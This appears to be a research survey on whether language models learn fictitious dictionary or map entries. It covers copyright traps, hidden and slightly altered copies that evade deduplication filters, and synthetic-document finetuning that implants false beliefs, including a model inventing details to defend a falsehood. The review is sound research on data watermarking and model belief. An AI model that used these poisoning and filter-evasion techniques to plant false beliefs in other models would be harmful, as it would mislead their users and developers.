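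The traps were unrelated to the books around them, which might have led the model to treat them as noise. To check this, Meeus and colleagues repeated a 50-token excerpt of the book itself 100 times, and the AUC was 0.49. Showing the model the 100 tokens before the trap helped a little, raising the AUC from 0.56 to 0.60 for the shortest traps with 1,000 copies.

Odd wording helped more. Among the longest traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Editors try to write plausible entries, but a model is likely to retain less of an entry that blends in well.

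Detecting what CroissantLLM trained on is unusually difficult because the model is small and trained on a great deal of text. Two existing methods for detecting whether a model trained on a whole book had reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on other models, but reached only 0.51 and 0.52 on CroissantLLM. The AUC for the traps was also still rising when training stopped.

Authors don't want to repeat a strange paragraph 1,000 times in a book. Meeus and colleagues suggest that an online publisher could spread the copies over many articles as text that readers can't see, and they confirmed that a standard web crawler picks up such text. This hidden text differs from the mountweazel, which any reader of the encyclopedia could find.

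### Copies that differ slightly

Developers can also easily remove identical passages. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore tested whether the copies need to be identical. They finetuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of its own 100-token trap. With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. When they replaced four tokens in every copy except the original, the AUC fell only to 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still better than the 0.59 from a single copy.

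On the same model, ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90 in this finetuning experiment and 0.55 in the pretraining experiment. The finetuning text was only 8.7 million tokens, about 340,000 times smaller than the pretraining text, and it was the last thing the model trained on. Every trap was also of the odd, memorable kind. Finetuning experiments are useful for comparing kinds of copies, but they make planted text look much easier to learn than it is in pretraining.

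In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) continued the training of four small models from different developers and measured how many exact copies of a passage would make it as detectable as a given set of altered copies. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced had as much effect as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. A copy with half of its tokens replaced still had as much effect as 0.13 to 0.19 of one.

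When other language models reworded the passage but kept its meaning, each paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 as much to memorization as an exact copy. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced by random ones, which destroys the meaning, contributed 0.43 as much. The paraphrases that contributed most happened to keep more of the original words. This kind of memorization is mainly of wording, though Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

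A model can quote a passage exactly even if its training text contains no exact copy. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on this while training a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none had appeared in training in exactly that form.

### Heritage Pie

A lexicographer who invents a word wants to plant a small fact, and the exact wording is secondary. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach with an invented dish called Heritage Pie. A language model supplied the name and lists of plausible countries, proteins, vegetables and fruits. A random choice from each list gave the pie its four attributes: Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents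 about the pie. The paper calls such a fiction a watermark because it marks the text that contains it.

They pretrained a small model, with 160 million weights, from scratch on 100 million tokens of ordinary text with the pie documents mixed in. Then they compared the model's loss on a plain statement of the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 control facts. Each control was the same statement with other attributes from the lists, so that the pie might come from France and contain turkey. The comparison gives a z-score:

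z = (loss on the planted fact − mean loss on the controls) ÷ standard deviation of the control losses

Suppose that the loss on the planted fact is 2.10, the mean loss on the controls is 2.60 and their standard deviation is 0.20. Then z = (2.10 − 2.60) ÷ 0.20 = −2.5. The planted fact is two and a half standard deviations easier to predict than a typical control. A loss that is lower by 0.50 means that the model gave each token of the planted version about 1.65 times the probability, on average. (These losses are illustrative.)

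The control losses roughly follow a normal curve, on which about 5% of values fall below −1.7, so Cui and colleagues treated any lower score as significant. Only about six in 1,000 controls would score as low as −2.5. The comparison is fair because the attributes were chosen at random. A model that was never trained on text about the pie might well predict Argentina more easily than Latvia, but the chance of drawing a combination among the easiest 5% is still only about one in 20.

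With 256 documents, the z-score was significant for every document length the researchers tested. At 200 tokens each, those documents come to 51,200 tokens, or about 0.05% of the training text. Longer documents reached significance with fewer copies. It made little difference whether the researchers added the text as separate documents or inserted it into existing ones. They also tested invented clothing, artworks and buildings. With few documents, some were much easier to detect than others, but with many documents, all were significant.

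Adding independent attributes made the watermark stronger. A fiction with four details has far more possible false versions than a fiction with one, so a low loss on the right combination is less likely to occur by chance. By this measure too, Mountweazel's biography would make a stronger watermark than a trap street.

The signal weakened as the researchers increased the training text from 100 million tokens toward a billion. Models with 410 million and a billion weights gave stronger signals than the small model with up to 256 documents. With more documents, their signals were weaker than the small model's, perhaps because 100 million tokens is too little text to train the larger models properly.

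Cui and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a large model, so they started with OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that had already been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They trained it further on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie, after which the z-score was −5.4. They then used a set of trivia questions for instruction tuning, which is finetuning that teaches a model to respond to requests. The z-score was then −4.6, so most of the signal remained.

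With most commercial chatbots, outsiders see only the answers and can't calculate the loss. To cover this case, the researchers asked the tuned model about each attribute 100 times. On average, 76.5% of the answers named the right attribute, far more than would have matched randomly chosen attributes. This is clear evidence that the model learned to recall the facts, but it doesn't show whether the model would reason from the pie's existence or keep asserting it when challenged.

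The 7-billion-weight experiment shows that a fairly large model can learn a planted fact and keep it through some later training, but not that the model would have learned the fact from 1,000 documents scattered over the preceding 2.5 trillion tokens. The pie documents came at the very end of training and made up about half a percent of the text in that last stage. The instruction tuning that followed was a single pass through one set of questions, which is lighter than what a commercial chatbot probably goes through.

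### From the sentence to the fact

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that a model that can nearly recite a text can't necessarily answer questions about it. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a structured fact sheet for each, listing the people, places and other details. From each sheet, GPT-4o then wrote documents in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept only those it couldn't answer without seeing the documents.

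Researchers finetuned Llama and Gemma models on mixtures of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models memorized the fact sheets fastest, and loss on the sheets soon fell almost to zero. But training on the sheets improved the models' answers less than training on the varied documents did, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

Like a fact sheet, a dictionary entry states its content once, as briefly as possible. These results suggest that this format may be a poor way to teach a model a fact it can use elsewhere. However, there were far fewer sheets than documents, so each sheet was repeated more often in training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of the format from the effect of having fewer and more repetitive examples.

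Their test was also flawed, because accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events the researchers had kept out of training as on questions about events the models had trained on. The models had apparently learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to be like, which helped them choose the right answers. Similarly, a model that has trained on thousands of a dictionary's real entries may have learned the house style well enough to guess how the editors would define an invented word. Control entries for such a test should therefore come from the same editors.

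Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn facts from text during pretraining in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted several kinds of text, including biographies of invented people. Each biography listed nine details, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and those that appeared 0 times served as controls.

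After 16 copies, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail if the tester showed it most of the biography. It was much less accurate when given only the person's name, which is all a user provides when asking a chatbot about Lillian Mountweazel. The chatbot may have the text of the entry in its weights and still not produce it. It may also recover one detail and not another. Wei and colleagues found that models retained occupations, email addresses and identification numbers differently from other details in the same biographies.

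They also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. With many copies, the larger of these models answered better from the name alone than the one trained on identical text.

Different measurements explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that a paraphrase is worth at most a third of an exact copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye measured how predictable one exact wording had become, which a paraphrase does little to increase. Wei and colleagues found that varied wording helped when they asked for the content from a new starting point. Cui and colleagues, who tested one plain statement after training on many different documents, got a result in between. More variety slightly weakened the signal when there were few documents but made little difference when there were many.

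### Number of copies or share of the text?

The result with the 256 pie documents could depend on the number of copies or on their share of the training text. If the number matters, the same 51,200 planted tokens would be enough for a training text of any size, and a publisher could produce them in an afternoon. If the share matters, a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens would need about 5 billion planted tokens, or some 26 million documents, which is far too many to be practical.

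A model remembers a planted text less well when the same number of copies appears in a larger training set, so the number of copies can't be all that matters. Cui and colleagues found this in very small models, and Wei and colleagues found it in models with 8 billion weights. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts the same number of times in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, the model trained on more text needed more copies to remember as much.

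But the share can be far smaller than 0.05%. Wei and colleagues measured how well loss alone separated planted biographies from unplanted ones in the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. The AUC was 0.54 with one copy, which is hardly better than chance, 0.65 with four copies, 0.90 with 16, and 1.0 with 64. Sixteen copies in 500 billion tokens is one copy for every 31 billion tokens. The pie experiment had one document for every 390,000 tokens, which is 80,000 times as frequent.

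| Experiment | Model's weights | Training tokens | Times the model met one fiction | Tokens per meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, pie | 160 million | 100 million | 256 | 390,000 | z below −1.7 |
| Wei and colleagues, biography | 8 billion | 500 billion | 16 | 31 billion | AUC 0.90 from loss |
| Wei and colleagues, biography | 8 billion | 500 billion | 64 | 7.8 billion | AUC 1.0 from loss |
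| Meeus and colleagues, 100-token trap | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 1.5 billion | AUC 0.61 from loss, 0.75 from the ratio |

The results come from different measures and different kinds of planted text. A z-score compares one fact with its own false versions, while an AUC compares many planted texts with many unplanted ones. Biographies full of random details were easier to detect than ordinary prose from little-read books, which reached an AUC of only 0.73 with 16 copies in the same model.

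For a rough estimate, suppose that only the rate in the biography experiment mattered. Ten trillion tokens is 20 times 500 billion, so a publisher would need 320 copies for an AUC of 0.90 and 1,280 for near-perfect separation. Even at 200 tokens each, 1,280 copies would total only about 250,000 tokens, which a publisher could produce and which is far less than 5 billion.

CroissantLLM's results give reason to doubt this estimate. Its most repeated traps appeared about 20 times as often, relative to the size of its training text, as a biography with 16 copies did for Wei's model, yet loss alone gave an AUC of only 0.61. CroissantLLM had about 2,300 training tokens per weight, compared with about 63 for Wei's model. A small model trained on that much text may have less capacity to memorize any particular passage, although the difference between traps and biographies probably explains part of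 the gap.

Larger models retain more. At the same number of copies, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model retained more than their 1-billion-weight model on every kind of planted text. The largest commercial models have many more weights than either, which should increase retention, but they also train on far more text, which should reduce it. No experiment of this kind has measured which effect is stronger at that scale.

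Researchers have mostly measured memorization using text that was already repetitive. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites a result by Carlini and colleagues that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. But Meeus and colleagues found that passages with many natural copies also tend to be more predictable, which makes the effect of copying hard to isolate. Their experiments and Wei's avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random.

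When a fiction appears during training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six smaller models with the planted text in only part of the run. When all of it came in the first quarter, the finished model retained none of it. When it came in the last quarter, the model retained more than if the same copies had been spread evenly. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that their model forgot most of the planted test answers it had seen only a few times. Four repetitions raised its score on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 raised it by 19. A publisher cannot control when its dictionary appears in a developer's training run.

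These results all concern detecting a fiction, mostly from a model's loss. Getting a model to state the fact takes more. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted descriptions of invented entities throughout a training run of 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked the probability the model assigned to the planted facts and added more descriptions if the model was falling behind. The planted text came to 26 million tokens in total, about 0.01% of the run. Even with text added in response to its progress, the model, admittedly a small one, answered only 25% of the questions about the entities correctly at the end.

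All of these results suggest that a model is unlikely to learn a fictitious entry from a single copy. If a chatbot correctly defines a secret entry, most likely its training text contained many copies or quotations of the entry, or the developer trained it on the reference work repeatedly or late in training.

### What removing duplicates does to an entry

Developers usually remove repeated text before training, because repeats waste computation and encourage verbatim memorization. According to *Merlin*, Lee and colleagues found that removing exact repeated passages cuts verbatim memorization about tenfold. One common filter compares whole documents and discards near-duplicates. Another, which takes more computation, deletes repeats of any passage of 50 or more tokens.

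A filter that removes duplicate documents would keep all 1,000 copies of a trap, because they are all inside one book. A filter that removes repeated runs of text would reduce a 100-token trap to a single copy, for which the AUC was 0.55. In their 2024 experiment, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye avoided this by replacing four evenly spaced tokens in each copy. No two copies of a 100-token trap then shared a run long enough for the filter to catch, and the model still memorized the trap well.

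The pie documents were harder still to remove. Cui and colleagues put 25 of them into 10 million tokens of text and applied both filters. The longest shared phrase, "The Heritage Pie is a", occurred five times and was much too short to delete. The two most similar documents scored 0.48 for similarity, and the filter acts only above 0.8. The researchers also built a filter to find planted text by looking for phrases that were unusually frequent or unusually hard to predict, but the pie documents still did not stand out from the rest.

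Ordinary text gets past the filters as well. In 2026, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Over 700,000 passages still appeared at least 1,000 times. The researchers estimated that a passage with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 close variants, with up to 14 small edits, and more than 20,000 looser ones. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that change little besides the name. Even after a filter removed repeated 50-token runs, such a passage would typically still have about 2,500 variants within 20 edits.

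At 30 or 40 tokens, a dictionary entry is too short for the 50-token filter to catch by itself. But a website that copies a whole dictionary also copies the neighboring entries, and together they make a run long enough to delete. If 20 websites carry the same pages of a dictionary, filtering may leave the model with one copy of a secret entry. The figures from *Hubble* therefore overstate how well the trap works. Wei and colleagues planted their texts in a collection that had already been through duplicate removal, so their 16 copies correspond to 16 that survive filtering.

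An exposed entry such as *esquivalience* is much more likely than a secret one to reach a model in a form it can learn. Each article about the entry surrounds the definition with different sentences. The quoted definition is short enough to escape the filter, and the articles differ too much for a document filter to discard them. They also restate the meaning in other words, which seems to help a model learn a fact.

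## Reciting a fiction and believing it

A person who has read the Harry Potter books can say who founded Hogwarts without believing that the school exists. Similarly, a language model might define *esquivalience* correctly without treating it as an ordinary English word. Asking "What does *esquivalience* mean?" won't show whether the model treats it as one, because the wording already implies that the word has a meaning.

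Researchers who study this say a model *believes* a claim if it treats the claim as true across many different questions, uses it when reasoning about other things, and keeps it when a user challenges it. This working definition describes behavior and leaves open whether a model has anything like human conviction. It excludes play-acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA, but can explain DNA to the next user who asks.

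### Four tests for an invented town

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made up a town called Harrowdeen as a test item in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* Suppose a mapmaker had printed it at a junction on a country road as a trap, without telling anyone.

The easiest test is to ask a model what settlement stands at the junction, without mentioning Harrowdeen, and to ask similar questions about control entries. A correct answer is evidence that the model has learned the entry, but the model may be reciting it without believing it.

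A harder test is to give the model a job in which the town matters but the question doesn't mention it, such as planning a delivery route that serves every settlement along the road. A model that includes a stop at Harrowdeen is using the map's false entry. Sutradhar and Roger set tasks of this kind. In one, they told the model in its instructions that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asked for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that allowed for climate and altitude. They also checked whether the model presented the false statement as its own knowledge. When Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, went along with such a statement, it almost always mentioned that the statement came from its instructions, which is closer to quoting the statement than to believing it.

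The tester can then challenge the model. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the user asks about the false fact, objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have checked authoritative references. The model passes only if it asserts the fact at the start and after both objections. Some models invent details to defend a false fact. The researchers had trained one small model to accept facts from its instructions, which in this case stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976, the model replied that Cupertino came from a rebranding in 2006. A tester should also challenge the model about a real hamlet near Harrowdeen, because a model that backs down about both places may simply defer to users.

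The last test is whether the model distinguishes Harrowdeen from well-known fiction. Sutradhar and Roger ask whether a thing is real or fictional, supply the first words of the answer, "It is", and read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible next words:

*p* = P(real) ÷ (P(real) + P(fictional))

As an illustration, if the model gives "real" a probability of 0.30 and "fictional" 0.10, *p* is 0.75. The researchers average *p* over three wordings of the question and three sets of instructions. A model that believed the map would score Harrowdeen close to Ravenglass, a real place in Cumbria, and far above Gotham. The tester also needs scores for invented town names that have never appeared in print, because some kinds of training make a model more likely to call any unfamiliar name real.

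### Implanting a false fact

Nobody appears to have run all of these tests on an entry from a real dictionary or map. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 24 false facts of their own, which they implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B after it had been trained as an assistant.

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning. For each false fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generated ideas for individual documents, and wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama on the combined set. They put a marker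 at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to produce it. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false versions of earlier events or subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The absurd ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity in which force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square.

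The researchers tested whether a model used an implanted fact by asking questions that depended on it indirectly. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (350°F is usual), they asked it to write code for a smart oven, list safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Models finetuned on synthetic documents mostly answered consistently with the implanted fact, unless it was egregiously false.

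Slocum and colleagues compared this with two other ways of giving a model a false fact. The first was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and the researchers used the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly edits the model's weights to change the stored link between a subject and an object, such as the link between the ideal temperature for baking a cake and 350°F. AlphaEdit did badly on almost every test. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without its consequences, perhaps because a story several paragraphs long doesn't divide neatly into subjects and objects.

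Prompted models did well on the indirect questions but often gave up the fact under pressure, so doing well on those questions may not show that a model believes what its instructions state. The finetuned models mostly kept asserting the fact, even when the user told them that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also kept defending it through a four-turn debate against another model, and often tried to persuade their opponent.

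Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers let another finetuned model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. It switched positions partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the numbers each produces inside the model, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, it classified the implanted version as true and the real version as false, both in finetuned models and in prompted ones. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained the classifier to pick out the false ones. It caught most of them but missed every false event dated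 after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Slocum and colleagues caution that the classifier's success doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the fact. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifier may have picked up on that.

### Which falsehoods take hold

The egregious facts were the hardest to implant. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The four tests do not form a strict hierarchy, since a model can use a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

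Fictitious entries are close to the easy end of this range. Editors try to make them plausible, and no text contradicts an invented word until somebody exposes it. The most similar facts in the study are events dated after the model's training data ended, which the strict classifier could not distinguish from real knowledge. But the untrained model already tended to accept those events because they were plausible, so their high scores are not all due to the synthetic documents.

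But a copied entry lacks the variety of the synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues compared sets of 40,000 documents, ranging from paraphrases of a single description to documents of many kinds. The paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much less well on indirect ones. Twenty websites that copy one dictionary are at the repetitive end of this range, so even a model that had learned an entry from them would probably be better at reciting it than at using it. Twenty copies are also far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents usually needed to implant a fact.

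### Labels that say a text is false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning would keep a model from believing false documents. At the top of every synthetic document, they added a sentence stating that someone had put the document into training data to make models believe something false. In another version, a longer preamble also identified which parts were false. A third version labeled the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

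All these warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model a labeled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model cited the disclaimer and identified the document as false, but training on the same document still implanted the fact.

One kind of label did work when the researchers finetuned a model on sample conversations. The instructions in those conversations stated that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instructions and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer asserted the facts. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of a document. Slocum and colleagues suggest that when the model is told to pretend, training changes how it plays a role rather than how it ordinarily answers.

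Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, measured the effect of labels on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Penman trained it on two main fictions, using about 10,000 documents for each, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. One, taken from an earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, was that the pop star Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. The other was an invented dentist in Portland, Brennan Reeve Holloway. The model also trained briefly on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented things, with one paragraph and five paraphrases for each. Labels before and after each document stated emphatically that nothing in it had happened.

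Penman counted an answer as resisting the fiction if it was coherent and treated the content as false. An answer that invented opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as accepting the fiction, even if it never stated that the dentist existed. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted:

| Planted fiction | Documents without labels | Documents with labels | Documents without labels, using Goggles |
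|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| Portland dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented things | 7% | 12% | 94% |

Averaged over the four rows, models trained on labeled documents treated the fiction as false about 9% of the time, no more often than models trained on documents without labels. The novelists most resemble Lillian Mountweazel because they are invented people with short biographies, and the labels made no difference for them.

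The last column shows the results of Penman's remedy, Goggles, a set of small networks that edit the changes to the model's weights during finetuning, before they are applied. To train these networks, Penman used them while finetuning the model on unlabeled documents, then compared its answers with those of a teacher. The teacher was the original model, given the source text and told to treat its content as fictional. Penman adjusted the networks until the finetuned model, without a label or the source text, answered much as the teacher did. The finished networks also worked on documents they had not been trained on.

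A second version of Goggles made the model attribute the documents to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It did slightly better than the first. Across both versions, models treated the fiction as false about 91% of the time. The model's scores on two general knowledge tests did not fall. But Penman tried Goggles on only one model, and Goggles stops working if finetuning changes the model in smaller steps than those used to train Goggles.

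It is unclear why labels fail. Training on the roughly 10,000 documents repeatedly adjusts the model to make it more likely to predict Sheeran's victory. The model can learn either that Sheeran wins in documents with this label or that Sheeran won, and the second is simpler. Penman suggests that the label may have little influence because it is short compared with the document. Penman also reports that Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn to respect the label, but that further finetuning eventually undoes this.

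### What this means for exposed entries

The labeling experiments give reason to doubt that all the coverage calling *esquivalience* a fake will keep a model from believing the word is real. A model could learn the definition from an article about the hoax without connecting it to the statement that the dictionary's editor made the word up. It might then suggest the word without comment to a user who wants a formal synonym for "shirking", even if it calls the word fake when asked about its history.

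The experiments differ from the coverage of *esquivalience*, though. Penman's labels appeared on documents that otherwise presented the fiction as true. An article about a mountweazel is mainly about the invention, including who made up the word, why, and how it was discovered. A model can learn these as ordinary facts, and they are hard to reconcile with a belief that the word is genuine. The experiments more closely resemble a website that reproduces the dictionary entry unchanged and adds a note that it is fictitious.

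The training was also unusually concentrated. Slocum and Penman took models that had finished the rest of their training and finetuned them on either thousands of documents about a single claim or only a few documents. Nobody has tested whether models ignore labels as much when a labeled entry is one short text in a pretraining collection.

Ordinary training can teach a model that something is fictional. Sutradhar and Roger asked the original Qwen3-8B about 24 famous fictions, including Hogwarts, Gotham and Sherlock Holmes, and it gave them an average probability of 0.002 of being real. But Hogwarts appears in an enormous amount of text about novels, films and an author, while *esquivalience* has had far less coverage. The model also gave an average probability of only 0.008 to things that Sutradhar and Roger had just made up. It evidently calls unfamiliar things fictional too, so a model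 that called Mountweazel fictional would not necessarily have learned that she was exposed as a fake.

### Losing track of what is real

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that finetuning models on confident documents about invented things makes them more likely to accept unrelated invented things as real too, an effect they call *reality drift*. They devised the real-or-fictional test that Sutradhar and Roger use.

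Sutradhar and Roger applied it to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each finetuned on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They asked about 24 real things and 24 invented ones of matching types, such as a real river and an invented river, all unrelated to the training. Their measure, separation, is the average *p* for the real things minus the average *p* for the invented ones. It is 1 for a model that always answers correctly with complete confidence, and 0 for one that cannot tell real things from invented ones.

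They also tested a model finetuned by their own method. During training, this method puts each false fact in a special tag in the model's instructions, followed by a document in which the fact is true. It is meant to produce a model that accepts any fact a researcher puts in the tag and otherwise behaves normally, so that researchers don't have to finetune a new model for each fact.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average *p* for real things | Average *p* for invented things | Separation |
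|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Finetuned on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Finetuned on many false facts, each in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

All of the loss came from invented things, as the models' confidence in real things did not fall. After training on documents about a single false fact, the models gave invented towns, minerals and painters they had never encountered about a one-in-three chance of existing, on average. They remained good at recognizing famous fiction, for which separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

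The model trained with tags lost less of its ability to tell real from invented than the others did, even though it had seen about 500,000 documents, some 50 times as many as each of them. So the amount of invented text can't be the only cause. The tag may have taught the model that strange claims hold only when a tag introduces them. But the training also included ordinary questions with the original model's own answers, which probably helped to preserve its normal behavior. And with only 24 pairs of things, chance could explain much of the drop from 0.938 to 0.842.

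Nutter and colleagues found larger drops in larger models. They finetuned Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about AI systems with hidden habits, such as a concern for animal welfare. Separation between real and made-up things fell from 0.87 to 0.31 in Qwen and from 0.78 to 0.23 in Llama. Finetuning also raised the probability Qwen gave to famous fictional things being real, from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter.

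The models' internal numbers showed a slightly different pattern. Nutter and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal numbers that true and false statements produce, then applied them to statements that real and made-up things exist. In Qwen, the average probability the classifier gave to such statements being true fell from 76% to 60% for real things, but rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. The model's answers about real things may therefore be steadier than its internal representation of them.

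Much of the damage seems to come from the timing of the training. Researchers usually train a model on synthetic documents after it has finished pretraining and assistant training. Nutter and colleagues instead took a copy that had only been through pretraining, trained it on the documents, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. Their models believed in the invented things in the documents at least as strongly as models trained the usual way, but avoided 68% of the drift on unrelated made-up things in Qwen and 78% in Llama. The researchers suspect that training on the documents last interferes with what the model learned in assistant training.

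Models normally train on dictionaries before that stage, and a dictionary contains a handful of fictitious entries rather than thousands of documents about one, so there is little reason to think that mountweazels make chatbots worse at telling real things from invented ones. Drift matters more to researchers who finetune a model on a planted entry and then ask it whether the thing exists. A model that calls Harrowdeen real after this training may be equally willing to accept an invented town that was not in the documents. It shows belief in Harrowdeen in particular only to the extent that it accepts Harrowdeen more readily than the other town.

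### Famous fictions and unseen inventions

Familiar fictions and new inventions can also affect a model differently when they appear in a prompt. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in 21 open models, using statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words. The statements include "Snozzberry is a type of berry", a familiar fiction from Roald Dahl, and "Dostab is a scencer", a new invention in which both nouns are made up.

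The researchers did not ask whether the models believed these statements. They put 100 of them at the start of a prompt, then asked whether a real, true statement was true, false or neither. They counted how many true statements a model had accepted without the list but no longer accepted with it. If a model accepted 80 true statements at first and then gave up 44 of them, its retraction rate would be 44 ÷ 80, or 55%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

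The new inventions generally made models retract more true statements than the familiar fictions did, and the retraction rate was often above 50%. This may be because a model already treats Snozzberry as something that exists only in stories, so seeing the word again does not change its other judgments. But a list of 100 nonsense sentences may also lead a model to misinterpret the question, and it might then answer "neither" more often even though its judgments have not changed.

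By this comparison, an exposed entry resembles the snozzberry, because many texts discuss it as an invention, and a secret entry is closer to "dostab". The resemblance to "dostab" is limited, because editors define their invented words in real ones. "Dostab" is defined only as a "scencer", but the entry for *esquivalience* gives a meaning that anyone can understand and use.

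## Trusted sources and true claims

Suppose that a language model passes every test of belief on a secret entry. It recalls the invented word, uses it without prompting and defends it when a user objects. One could conclude that the model confuses authority with truth, since it accepts a falsehood only because a good dictionary printed it. The argument goes like this:

1. The dictionary is nearly always right.
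2. This entry is false.
3. The model accepts the entry.
4. So the model follows the dictionary and not the truth.

Step 1 is true of most dictionaries, but not of every reference work. In *Mountweazel* (Zaltzman, 2015), Eley Williams, who was then finishing a doctorate on fake dictionary words, mentioned *Appleton's Cyclopaedia* of the late 1880s. It has an estimated 200 or more false entries, possibly because the publisher paid contributors by the word. Step 2 is easy to establish when the publisher admits the invention, as Oxford's editor-in-chief did with *esquivalience*. Testing can establish step 3.

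Even if all three are true, step 4 doesn't follow, because a careful human reader who cares about the truth would accept the entry too. Williams described the usual attitude as "if it's in the dictionary, it is true". Before August 2005, a reader who looked up *esquivalience* found a plausible entry that no other book contradicted.

Trusting the dictionary is also a good way to be right about rare words. Suppose five of a dictionary's 100,000 entries are invented. A reader who accepts every entry is right 99.995% of the time. A reader who rejects the strangest 1% throws out at least 995 genuine words to avoid at most five fakes.

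Step 4 needs a case in which the dictionary and the other evidence disagree, and the model sides with the dictionary anyway.

### A flawless entry and a flawed one

An editor might plant two invented words in a dictionary. The first is presented as an obsolete Scots word for a damp cellar, with a believable spelling, date and origin. The second is dated to 1620 but derived from the surname of a chemist born in 1810. A careful reader will accept the first but reject the second, because it predates the chemist it is supposedly named after.

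Suppose one model accepts whatever the dictionary prints, while another compares each entry with everything else it has learned. Both accept the cellar entry, and they differ only on the chemist entry. Accepting a flawless entry is not evidence of good or bad judgment, so a test of judgment needs flawed entries.

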